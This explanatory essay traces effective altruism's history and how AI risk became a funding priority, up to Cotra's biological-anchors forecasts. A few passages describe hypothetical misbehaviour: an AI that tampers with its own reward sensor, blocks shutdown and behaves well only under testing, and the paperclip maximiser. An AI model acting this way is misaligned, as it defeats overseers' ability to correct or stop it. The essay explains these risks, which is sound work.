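# Effective altruism, belief in near-term artificial general intelligence, and AI policy

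## What effective altruism is and what counts as a link to it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how their money and working lives can do the most good. It formed in Britain and the United States between about 2007 and 2011, and at first focused mainly on charities that fight disease and poverty in poor countries. Some of its members and donors also came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might arrive within decades and might end in catastrophe. They paid for research, training and advocacy on the subject when few governments gave it attention. By September 2026 the movement was prominent enough that the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new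 AI bogeyman*, Axios).

In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, the political theorist Yascha Mounk interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. MacAskill described effective altruism as asking how one can do the most good with one's time or money, and then doing it. He thought that few people dispute this principle, and that the real disagreements are about which causes, charities and careers follow from it. Mounk doubted this, because people who give to their church or home town may not want to do good in general, so telling them that malaria nets would do more good won't persuade them. MacAskill agreed that people give for many reasons, including fairness and loyalty, but argued that anyone comfortably off in a rich country should also want to help strangers, since a few thousand dollars can save a child's life.

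### Origins

That reply rests on an argument much older than the movement. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer discussed the plight of nine million refugees from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but all donors together had given about £65 million. Singer started from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He then argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond therefore ought to wade in, because getting muddy clothes is insignificant compared with the child's death.

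Most readers accept the pond case, but Singer's principle is harder to accept because it applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help. Under it, a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a child ten yards away. Singer considered the objection that nobody owes more than £5 if £5 from everyone would be enough. He answered that the argument would work if everyone did give £5, but they do not.

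Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that buying new clothes just to look well dressed is wrong. In his view, even a weaker principle, which requires us to prevent only very bad things and never to sacrifice anything morally significant, would fundamentally change life in rich countries. One objection was that such a strict code would lead people to give up on morality altogether. Singer thought this unlikely, and argued that what people can bring themselves to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect.

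GiveWell's *Our Story* recounts how eight friends in finance tried in their spare time to work out where to donate, and how they asked private foundations to share what they had learned but were refused. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and turned the project into an organisation that researches charities. They wanted to know how much good a charity did. Existing efforts to rate charities looked at things like overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP in an explainer that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried in 2026.

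A guest post on GiveWell's blog, *My donation for 2009*, illustrates the method. In it, Dario Amodei, then a physics graduate student at Princeton and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explained how he had chosen a charity for a $10,000 gift. His choice came down to VillageReach, which improves the delivery of vaccines to children, and Stop TB, which funds tuberculosis treatment through governments. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach averted an infant death for about $545, and that Stop TB averted a death for between $150 and $750. Amodei judged an adult's death two or three times worse than an infant's, which by his own values made Stop TB two to three times as cost-effective.

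He still gave to VillageReach. He could check most of the steps between his donation and a vaccinated child, while Stop TB's drugs passed through several layers of government that he could not observe. He also wanted to reward a small charity for careful work. He hoped the gift would save about 20 children, but conceded that effects he could not estimate, such as those on population growth, could outweigh his whole argument.

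In Oxford, meanwhile, MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 to find more donors. Its members pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income, and 64 people joined in the first year. The University of Oxford (2022) reported more than 7,000 members by March 2022 and over $2.5 billion in pledges, including money the members had yet to earn. By the organisation's own undated count, 9,646 members have given about $381 million so far. A public pledge also fits Singer's point about expectations, since members can see that others give as much as they do.

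MacAskill and Benjamin Todd then applied the same reasoning to careers. They gave a lecture in February 2011, and after several listeners decided to change their plans, they founded 80,000 Hours, a career advice service named after the hours in a working life of 40 years, 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. More than 3,000 people have since told its staff that they moved to a career with more impact because of its advice, though some of them might have moved anyway.

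The two Oxford groups needed a shared legal entity so that they could hire staff. According to MacAskill's paper *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people voted on a name for it on 3 December 2011. They chose the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the movement took its name from the organisation. According to the Centre's *Our history*, it has run the EA Global conferences since 2015, it relaunched the movement's online forum in 2018, and it pays or trains the organisers of local and university groups. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours have since become independent of the Centre.

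The Centre does not direct the movement, which has no leader or official spokesperson, according to AFP's report in the Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). No organisation can therefore commit "effective altruists" to a view about AI, and there is no membership list to check when someone denies belonging.

### Causes, terms and donors

Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami and a supporter of EA, named its three big causes in the explainer in The Standard: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. He called the last "the most controversial one". Each has its own organisations. GiveWell works on global poverty, and Animal Charity Evaluators, which began inside 80,000 Hours in 2012, ranks charities that help animals. Global catastrophic risks include pandemics, nuclear war and, above all in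 recent years, advanced AI.

How far AI has displaced effective altruism's other causes depends on whether one counts attention or money. Staff at 80,000 Hours have ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and in 2025 they turned most of their effort to it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in the Khaleej Times that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but said that global health and development had received much more money for many years. He has an interest in presenting the movement as broad, but AI can lead in emphasis while trailing in funding, because career advisers can change their focus far more quickly than donors can redirect a budget for malaria nets.

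Definitions of AGI differ, so two forecasters can name different years without disagreeing if one requires a machine that matches the best specialists and the other a machine that matches an ordinary office worker. *Transformative AI*, a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so a very capable system that people hardly used would not qualify. *Timelines* are forecasts of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities by date. A forecaster's *median date* is the year by which they give a 50% chance that it has arrived. A forecaster whose median is 2050 may still see a 10% chance of arrival by 2035, and may think that chance worth preparing for.

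*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, such as under a tyranny that could never be removed. It is narrower than global catastrophic risk, which also includes disasters from which humanity would recover. *Longtermism* is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in moral decisions. A longtermist can argue that if the future may hold vastly more people than are alive now, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction matters a great deal. But someone who expects AGI within twenty years and thinks it could kill everyone has enough reason to worry for the sake of people alive today, without accepting longtermism.

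A handful of donors supplied much of the money. The largest are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple founded their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, the same year that GiveWell (2011) introduced Tuna as a member of its board. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, and the couple are its main funders, according to its *About Us*. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has paid for work on all three causes and is the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours. By August 2022 it had given the Centre for Effective Altruism over $34.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, has funded research on existential risk and invested early in Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the Future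 Fund, which gave the Centre nearly $14 million before FTX collapsed in 2022. He is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

### Two neighbours

Commentators often count two other groups as part of EA. One is the rationalist community, which grew up online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Its members set out to reason better about evidence and probability, and Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The community shares many people and ideas with EA. Even the name appeared in rationalist and futurist writing before EA adopted it. In 2003 a contributor to a futurist wiki argued, under the heading "effective altruism", that work towards a technological singularity did more good than a gift to an AIDS charity, and Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007. Still, someone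 can be a rationalist without giving anything away, or donate a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets without ever having read LessWrong.

AI safety is a field of research on how to keep AI systems under human control and prevent them from doing serious harm. EA donors have supported the field for years, and EA career advisers steer people towards it. But its researchers also include academics, company engineers and civil servants who came to it by other routes, and many of them reject the EA label. The staff of 80,000 Hours count themselves part of both the EA and AI safety communities, and they list the two separately.

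### Four kinds of link

When a journalist or an official calls a person "linked to effective altruism", the phrase can mean any of four things.

- **Self-description.** The person calls themselves an effective altruist. This is the clearest evidence about belief, though a poor guide to conduct: Bankman-Fried was a vocal champion of the movement.
- **Employment.** The person has worked for an EA organisation, and so has probably spent years among its arguments. People also leave such jobs because they have come to disagree.
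- **Funding.** The person or their employer has taken money from an EA donor. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as Scribner notes, and few people would call OpenAI an EA organisation on that account.
- **Acquaintance.** The person knows people in the movement. MacAskill reportedly put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, which says next to nothing about Musk's opinions.

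Whether Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, have a link to effective altruism depends on what counts as one. By self-description, they do not. Scribner reports that neither has identified as an effective altruist, and Dario Amodei says that he is not part of the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was a bit outdated. She later gave Time a softer answer, comparing herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology without having a political affiliation.

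Dario and Daniela Amodei have very close personal ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, was once Dario's roommate and is now Daniela's husband. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to help develop its safety strategy. Employment and funding are intermediate kinds of link. Dario Amodei was for a time a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and GiveWell (2012) compiled notes of a conversation with him and seven others. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried put money into Anthropic in its early years, but as investors, who buy a stake in the hope of profit.

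Some of the evidence doesn't fit neatly under any of the four headings. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and his post about VillageReach is a clear example of EA reasoning, although he wrote it before the movement had a name. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and quoted Amodei as writing that wealthy people "have an obligation" to help address inequality, a sentiment similar to Singer's. But a promise to give away wealth need not be a promise to give it to EA causes, and many rich people with no tie to the movement have made large pledges.

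If self-description decides the matter, Anthropic's leaders are not effective altruists. But there is good evidence that they have moved among effective altruists for most of their adult lives, and their denials don't weaken it. That is why Daniela Amodei's remark to Wired struck many people inside the movement as evasive. The claim that matters most for policy is that Dario Amodei warns about AI because effective altruists taught him to. Neither his family ties nor his early donations establish this. His 2010 post compared vaccines with tuberculosis drugs and did not mention AI.

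## 2003 to 2017: How artificial intelligence became a priority

The case for treating AI as a charitable cause rests partly on a broader argument about human extinction. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other stars, and asked what this implies for someone who wants to do as much good as possible.

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros). If an average star could sustain ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. More than ten trillion potential lives would then be lost for every second of delay in settling it. He also gave a far larger estimate for simulated minds running on computers powered by stars. A star might supply 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain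 takes about 10¹⁷ at most, so some 10³⁸ lives would be lost in a century's delay. He did not defend the exact figures, since his argument depends only on their being huge.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that a utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could bring space settlement forward by decades at most, so losing the future altogether would be far worse than reaching it late. He reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, for example, one per cent of that time is 10 million years. Effective altruists still cite the paper, but according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase to mean the loss from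 extinction rather than the loss from delay.

The reasoning uses expected value, which is how good an outcome is multiplied by the probability of bringing it about. Dario Amodei hoped that his $10,000 gift to VillageReach would save about 20 children. If the same $10,000 were spent on preventing extinction and lowered the risk by one part in 10²⁰, a change far too small to measure, it would save an expected 1,000 lives using Bostrom's lower figure of 10²³ people. That is 50 times as many as the vaccines. With his higher figure, it would save an expected billion billion lives, more than any gift to people alive today could, because there are only about eight billion of them.

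This holds only for someone who counts a life in the distant future as much as a life now and thinks that creating happy people is good in itself. Bostrom also considered the "person-affecting" view, on which we owe something only to people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would be bad mainly because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing extinction very important but not far more important than addressing those problems. He added that someone with this view might want technology to arrive sooner, so that people already alive could survive to enjoy it, and would have to weigh that against safety.

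A more common objection is to the tiny probability. If one part in 10²⁰ is enough to outweigh 20 children, almost any story about saving the future could oblige everyone to give money, and the obligation would grow with the benefit the story promises. This problem is called Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your money and claims he can help or harm so many people that, on a strict calculation, you ought to pay however little you believe him.

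People who work on AI risk usually reply that the probabilities are not tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI transforms the world within twenty years and a 5% chance that it would then kill everyone, and that a research programme could remove a thousandth of that danger. The programme would lower the risk of extinction by five in a million, which saves an expected 40,000 of the people now alive, without counting future generations. These numbers are invented, but evidence could raise or lower each of them. The share of the danger that research can remove is the hardest to estimate, and donors have no reason to give if their money cannot reduce the risk, however large it is.

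### The Singularity Institute and the refusal of 2012

The charity that argued for making AI a priority was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, met some of its supporters in 2007. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, he recalled that people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman pointed him to Bostrom's argument and presented AI as a particularly important risk. He found the idea fascinating and could follow its basic logic. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he assumed that the experts had good counterarguments they had not bothered to publish.

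In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He still did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. A year later he argued the point with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer and a major donor to the Institute. In their written exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011), Tallinn hoped for research on tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it strayed from expected behaviour. He admitted that nobody could yet assess the value of such tools, because it was unclear when they might matter. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his problem with the work.

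GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Institute, and Karnofsky answered them in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He summarised the Institute's argument that someone might build an AGI vastly more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years. The AGI would pursue whatever goal its makers had given it, and humans could not stop it. Because the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible, almost any goal would lead to disaster unless the makers specified it with great care. Researchers therefore needed to work out in advance how to specify a "Friendly" goal, one in reasonable harmony with what humans want.

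Karnofsky doubted that such research could make an AGI safe. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the Institute switched on an AGI, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had first checked a formal argument that the design was safe. The argument might contain a mistake, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine's model of the world might be wrong in ways that people discovered too late. He thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and this one would have to work on the first attempt.

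He also thought that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a *tool*. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An *agent* does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, and Karnofsky saw no reason why AGI should be different. A tool AGI would have no goal of its own and so no motive to deceive anyone, and it could help people study the safety of agents before they built any. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even a machine that only answered questions would need goals to decide what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and noted that it did not explain why ordinary software did not need them.

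His other main objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on too many particular things happening. Specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

He was just as critical of the organisation. It had published a great deal without answering his objections, had few impressive endorsements and avoided tests of its own ability. Its staff seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Some supporters told him that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument as a form of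 Pascal's Mugging, and pointed out that the Institute's most prominent people also rejected it.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, conceded many of the criticisms, especially those about its past competence. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said that the Institute was already making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky thought existential risk was a promising field for donors and planned to investigate it. He believed that a very powerful agent would probably cause disaster however carefully people designed it, but he doubted whether anyone would need to build one and whether the Institute could help. He could therefore come to accept AI as a cause without retracting most of what he had written.

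### What changed his mind

The decisive question for Karnofsky was why so few experts seemed worried. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had expected them to have strong reasons, perhaps based on the difference between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning, and they told him that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and had no particular argument against worrying.

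Karnofsky did not accept all of the Institute's outlook. In January 2014 he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he was interested in global catastrophic risks and saw no very sharp line between these and extinction risks (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014, *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*). That month his staff began a brief investigation of AI. By June he guessed that justified confidence was not the reason for the field's inaction.

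Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) summarises its central argument, which is that AI might quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and might then be an extremely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that runs a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. The AI understands that people would object, but it still pursues the goal they gave it, which was the wrong one.

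When Karnofsky skimmed the book before publication, he thought it was a clearer version of what MIRI had argued for years, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it drew praise from public figures. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right values. The critics did not impress Karnofsky. None that he saw used the tool argument, which made him doubt that the argument explained the experts' silence.

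In early 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that Tallinn had helped found, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Reports from the meeting convinced Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had expected did not exist. Afterwards, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

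The letter is weak evidence that its signatories feared a loss of control over AI, because its wording was so broad. GiveWell's staff acknowledged this, but reasoned that the letter supported concern either way. Either the signatories worried about losing control, which was a reason to take the danger seriously, or they had signed without looking closely at the question, which suggested that nobody competent was watching it. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that experts had already examined the danger and dismissed it. It does not help show how large the danger is, because no reading of the letter could have counted as evidence against the danger.

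Progress in machine learning also weakened Karnofsky's case for tools. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on data, and reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. With reinforcement learning, an agent might well be easier to build than a tool, and both methods produce systems whose workings are very hard to inspect. In 2012 he had considered this possible but unlikely. Meanwhile, MIRI had become better run, and he had come to trust the effective altruism community more.

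He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the problem mixed technical and social questions that belonged to no branch of computer science. In future he would be less ready to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an argument, and would give more weight to what interested effective altruists. This was reasonable, since he had misread the experts' silence, but it also weakened an outside check on the community's ideas. Ben Garfinkel, who found some newer arguments about AI risk plausible, later complained that the classic ones had received too little scrutiny for the investment they attracted. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports that he found very little writing on catastrophic AI accidents apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays.

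### The forecast of 2016

Karnofsky, by now in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI, explained his new position in two posts in 2016. He began with *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 6 May, which covers what sort of AI mattered to the funder and when it might arrive. People could disagree about which transitions are as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, so he also gave a more detailed definition of transformative AI. A system meets it if it fits any of these descriptions:

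- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main cause of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, unaided and for about what a human worker would cost.
- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, for example as a means of surveillance or as autonomous weapons.

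AGI would probably qualify as transformative AI, but so might a system that greatly sped up scientific research and could do little else. A broader definition makes an early arrival more likely, and Karnofsky said that his forecast depended on there being many possible routes. The definition still requires a very large change. Muehlhauser (2019), who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most readers confused the term with the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed in business. He charted six measures of human well-being and power through recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. He also explained that AI developments need only make such a change more or less inevitable within the period, as had perhaps happened with the industrial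 revolution by 1810, before most of its effects appeared.

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, restated the forecast as more than 10% by 2036, so that the deadline would not move back each year.

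Part of the evidence came from surveys of AI researchers. In the survey Karnofsky found most useful, researchers estimated the years by which there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 10% chance was 2024 and the average was 2034, both within the 20 years he was considering. He put little weight on this because researchers had mostly answered off the cuff, and those who agreed to answer might have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. On the other hand, they might have overlooked how fast money and people were entering the field. Other estimates suggested that an affordable computer might already match the processing power of a brain, but having the hardware does not mean that anyone knows how to program it.

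He relied much more on conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others were drafting a document on the "core open problems" of AI, the kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. The list did not look especially long, and several problems might share a solution or be solved by improved deep learning. None clearly needed decades of trial and error. The group's combined views suggested a probability of at least 10%.

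Recent results made this easier to believe. In a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. The error rate in transcribing recorded speech fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Deep learning had contributed to all of these results, which suggested that a few general methods might work for many different tasks. Karnofsky thought that one to three further breakthroughs of similar importance might be enough for transformative AI. He also accepted that progress might instead require a separate insight for each human ability, as it mostly had in the past.

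Some people told Karnofsky to discount AI researchers' forecasts because the researchers had been wrong before. He agreed that they had badly overestimated progress in at least one earlier period, and said he might well have believed them at the time. But he found that they had been fairly cautious since the 1970s. He also thought that such an extreme prediction needed strong but not overwhelming support, since the world had already been through two comparable transitions in 10,000 years.

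This was also his answer to the charge of Pascal's Mugging. He still held that people may not call a probability reasonably high just because they cannot prove it is very low. But he argued that his 10% came from an investigation, and that he would have given a much lower figure if his advisers had found a longer and more varied list of problems. For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

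Outsiders could not check the evidence that mattered most to Karnofsky. He acknowledged that surveys and trends alone would not justify his view. He also said that his three main advisers were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and that a reader would need similar relationships, or technical expertise, to reach the same conclusion. Events cannot easily prove him wrong either, since a forecaster who gives something a 10% chance expects that it probably will not happen.

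His account is also relevant to whether effective altruists taught Amodei to worry about AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Amodei and Steinhardt joined Karnofsky in a meeting with MIRI in 2013, and that Amodei suggested to Open Philanthropy's staff that military uses of AI might be among the most serious and least studied risks. At least some of the influence therefore went from Amodei to Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder.

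### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance (how many people they affect and how deeply), neglectedness (how little attention others give them) and tractability (whether more work would help). Karnofsky applied these tests to AI in his second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He announced a larger "bet" on AI that year than on any other cause. The bet would consist mainly of senior staff time, because he saw few grants that were ready to make.

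Karnofsky judged AI important because of how much good or harm it could do. He expected it to do good on the whole, for example through better medicine and faster science, but saw two ways in which transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe. Terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse it, or it might cause an accident by pursuing a badly specified goal. He gave the example of a system that learns to play a video game by maximising its score. A much more capable system with access to the real world might find that it could earn the highest reward by altering its own reward sensor and preventing anyone from switching it off, and it might do this only after behaving well in every test. Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, since people would try to prevent it, but he considered the stakes so high that even a 10% chance of the technology arriving within 20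 years made AI stand out from his other causes. Job losses worried him less, because they would probably come gradually and other people were already studying them.

Few people were working on these dangers. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, each had a budget of about $1 million in 2015. Most organisations in the field had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff came from mainstream AI research. Musk was the only other large private donor Karnofsky knew of. In 2015 Karnofsky had worried that Musk's gift and the attention to *Superintelligence* meant the field no longer needed his support, but he changed his mind after a survey of the field.

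His biggest doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and it is hard to prepare for a technology that does not exist. He used to think that the methods of the day would be obsolete by the time it arrived. But if it arrived within 20 years, the case that worried him most, current research was more likely to be relevant. His advisers had also shown him technical problems that researchers could start on at once, such as how a system could infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Even if none of this work proved useful, funding could build a community of experts who would be ready later.

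To test his views, Karnofsky's team asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and held 25, making a special effort to find sceptics. They met fewer strong critics than they expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive. However, most had not thought much about the subject, and a few well-known researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, so the team heard less opposition than there was.

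The post ends with his reservations. He might be in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. Companies and academics might deal with the risks without his help, catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent, and planning for such a distant technology might be futile. He also feared that publicity would encourage exaggerated news stories and hasty laws. He wrote that government regulation of AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, because it could slow useful technology or drive research underground or abroad. He was willing to fund independent analysis of when governments should step in, even if the analysts only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

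### The grant to OpenAI

Dewey reported that by 2017 Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal, and smaller grants to other professors so that its staff could get to know them. It had also funded MIRI, despite Karnofsky's earlier refusal. Dewey reviewed the three tests after a year and thought that the field was still badly neglected and that progress looked easier than before. One of his main criteria was whether a project would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years.

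The $30 million that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI in 2017 was a different kind of grant. OpenAI was a nonprofit company that did AI research itself. Dewey called it "a really active partnership", in which the two organisations would pool their talents instead of Open Philanthropy simply paying for work already planned. He admitted it was too early to know what results to expect.

The best argument for the grant is based on the forecast. If transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, the companies developing it will make many of the important decisions, and a funder who works closely with one of them may be able to influence those decisions. Dewey was also encouraged that safety researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, a potential rival, had worked together on a way to train AI from people's ratings of its behaviour. That project, which Open Philanthropy had not funded,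 showed that researchers at competing laboratories could cooperate on safety.

Open Philanthropy's own writing provides a good case against the grant. OpenAI was not short of money. Karnofsky had noted in 2016 that its backers had committed $1 billion, so the $30 million grant equaled only 3% of that commitment. He and Dewey had both warned that a race to build powerful AI would leave less time and money for safety, and supporting one competitor could speed up such a race. Personal ties also made it harder to judge the grant independently. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so it was partnering with a company whose staff it relied on for advice about AI.

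## 2018 to 2022: Estimating when transformative AI would arrive

Outsiders could check little of the evidence behind Karnofsky's 2016 forecast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, then built a model whose numbers anyone could inspect and change. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors*, his Astral Codex Ten review of her work, that Open Philanthropy had asked her to report on when human-level AI would arrive. She posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong in September 2020. It ran to over 200 pages with its appendices, according to *Grokking Bioanchors* by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the charts widely, because they did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

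Cotra also defined transformative AI more exactly, in a passage that Matthew Barnett later quoted in an EA Forum comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Growth in the world economy sped up about tenfold over the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to 1% after 1850. Cotra counted software as transformative if it could cause another tenfold acceleration. That meant raising growth from 2% to 3% a year to 20% to 30%, at which rate the economy would more than double within four years. She assumed that people would use the software wherever it was profitable, so slow adoption would not disqualify it. She called this a very extreme standard, since most economists doubt that even 6% a year is plausible this century.

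### The biological anchors

A neural network learns by trial and error, and each trial takes computation. Researchers measure the total in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra wanted to know how many FLOP a transformative model would take to train, and when someone could afford them.

Nobody had trained such a model, so she looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors.

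- **Lifetime.** Training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up.
- **Neural network.** The model is about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains. Cotra made three versions of this anchor, for tasks with short, medium and long training horizons.
- **Genome.** The human genome gives a guide to how large the model must be.
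- **Evolution.** Training takes as much computation as all animals have performed in the history of life, since natural selection needed that much to produce the human brain.

The training horizon is roughly how long the model must work on a task before it gets feedback on its performance. A million attempts at an hour-long task take far more computation than a million attempts at a one-second task. Cotra's short horizons ran from one second to about 17 minutes, and her longer ones from hours to years.

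It is hard to say which horizon applies, because people can often break a long task into short ones. As Karnofsky explained in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a model that has learned to add a good next sentence to an unfinished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step, without practising on whole essays. Nobody knew whether scientific research could be divided in the same way. The report's technical reviewers found this its most contentious part.

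Cotra's central estimates, which a commenter quoted in the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, were these:

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Time for the requirement to halve | FLOP needed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
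| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

The highest estimate is ten trillion times the lowest. Cotra combined the estimates by weighting each anchor. Epoch AI explains that the weights added up to 90%, and she kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The neural network anchors had the most influence on the result.

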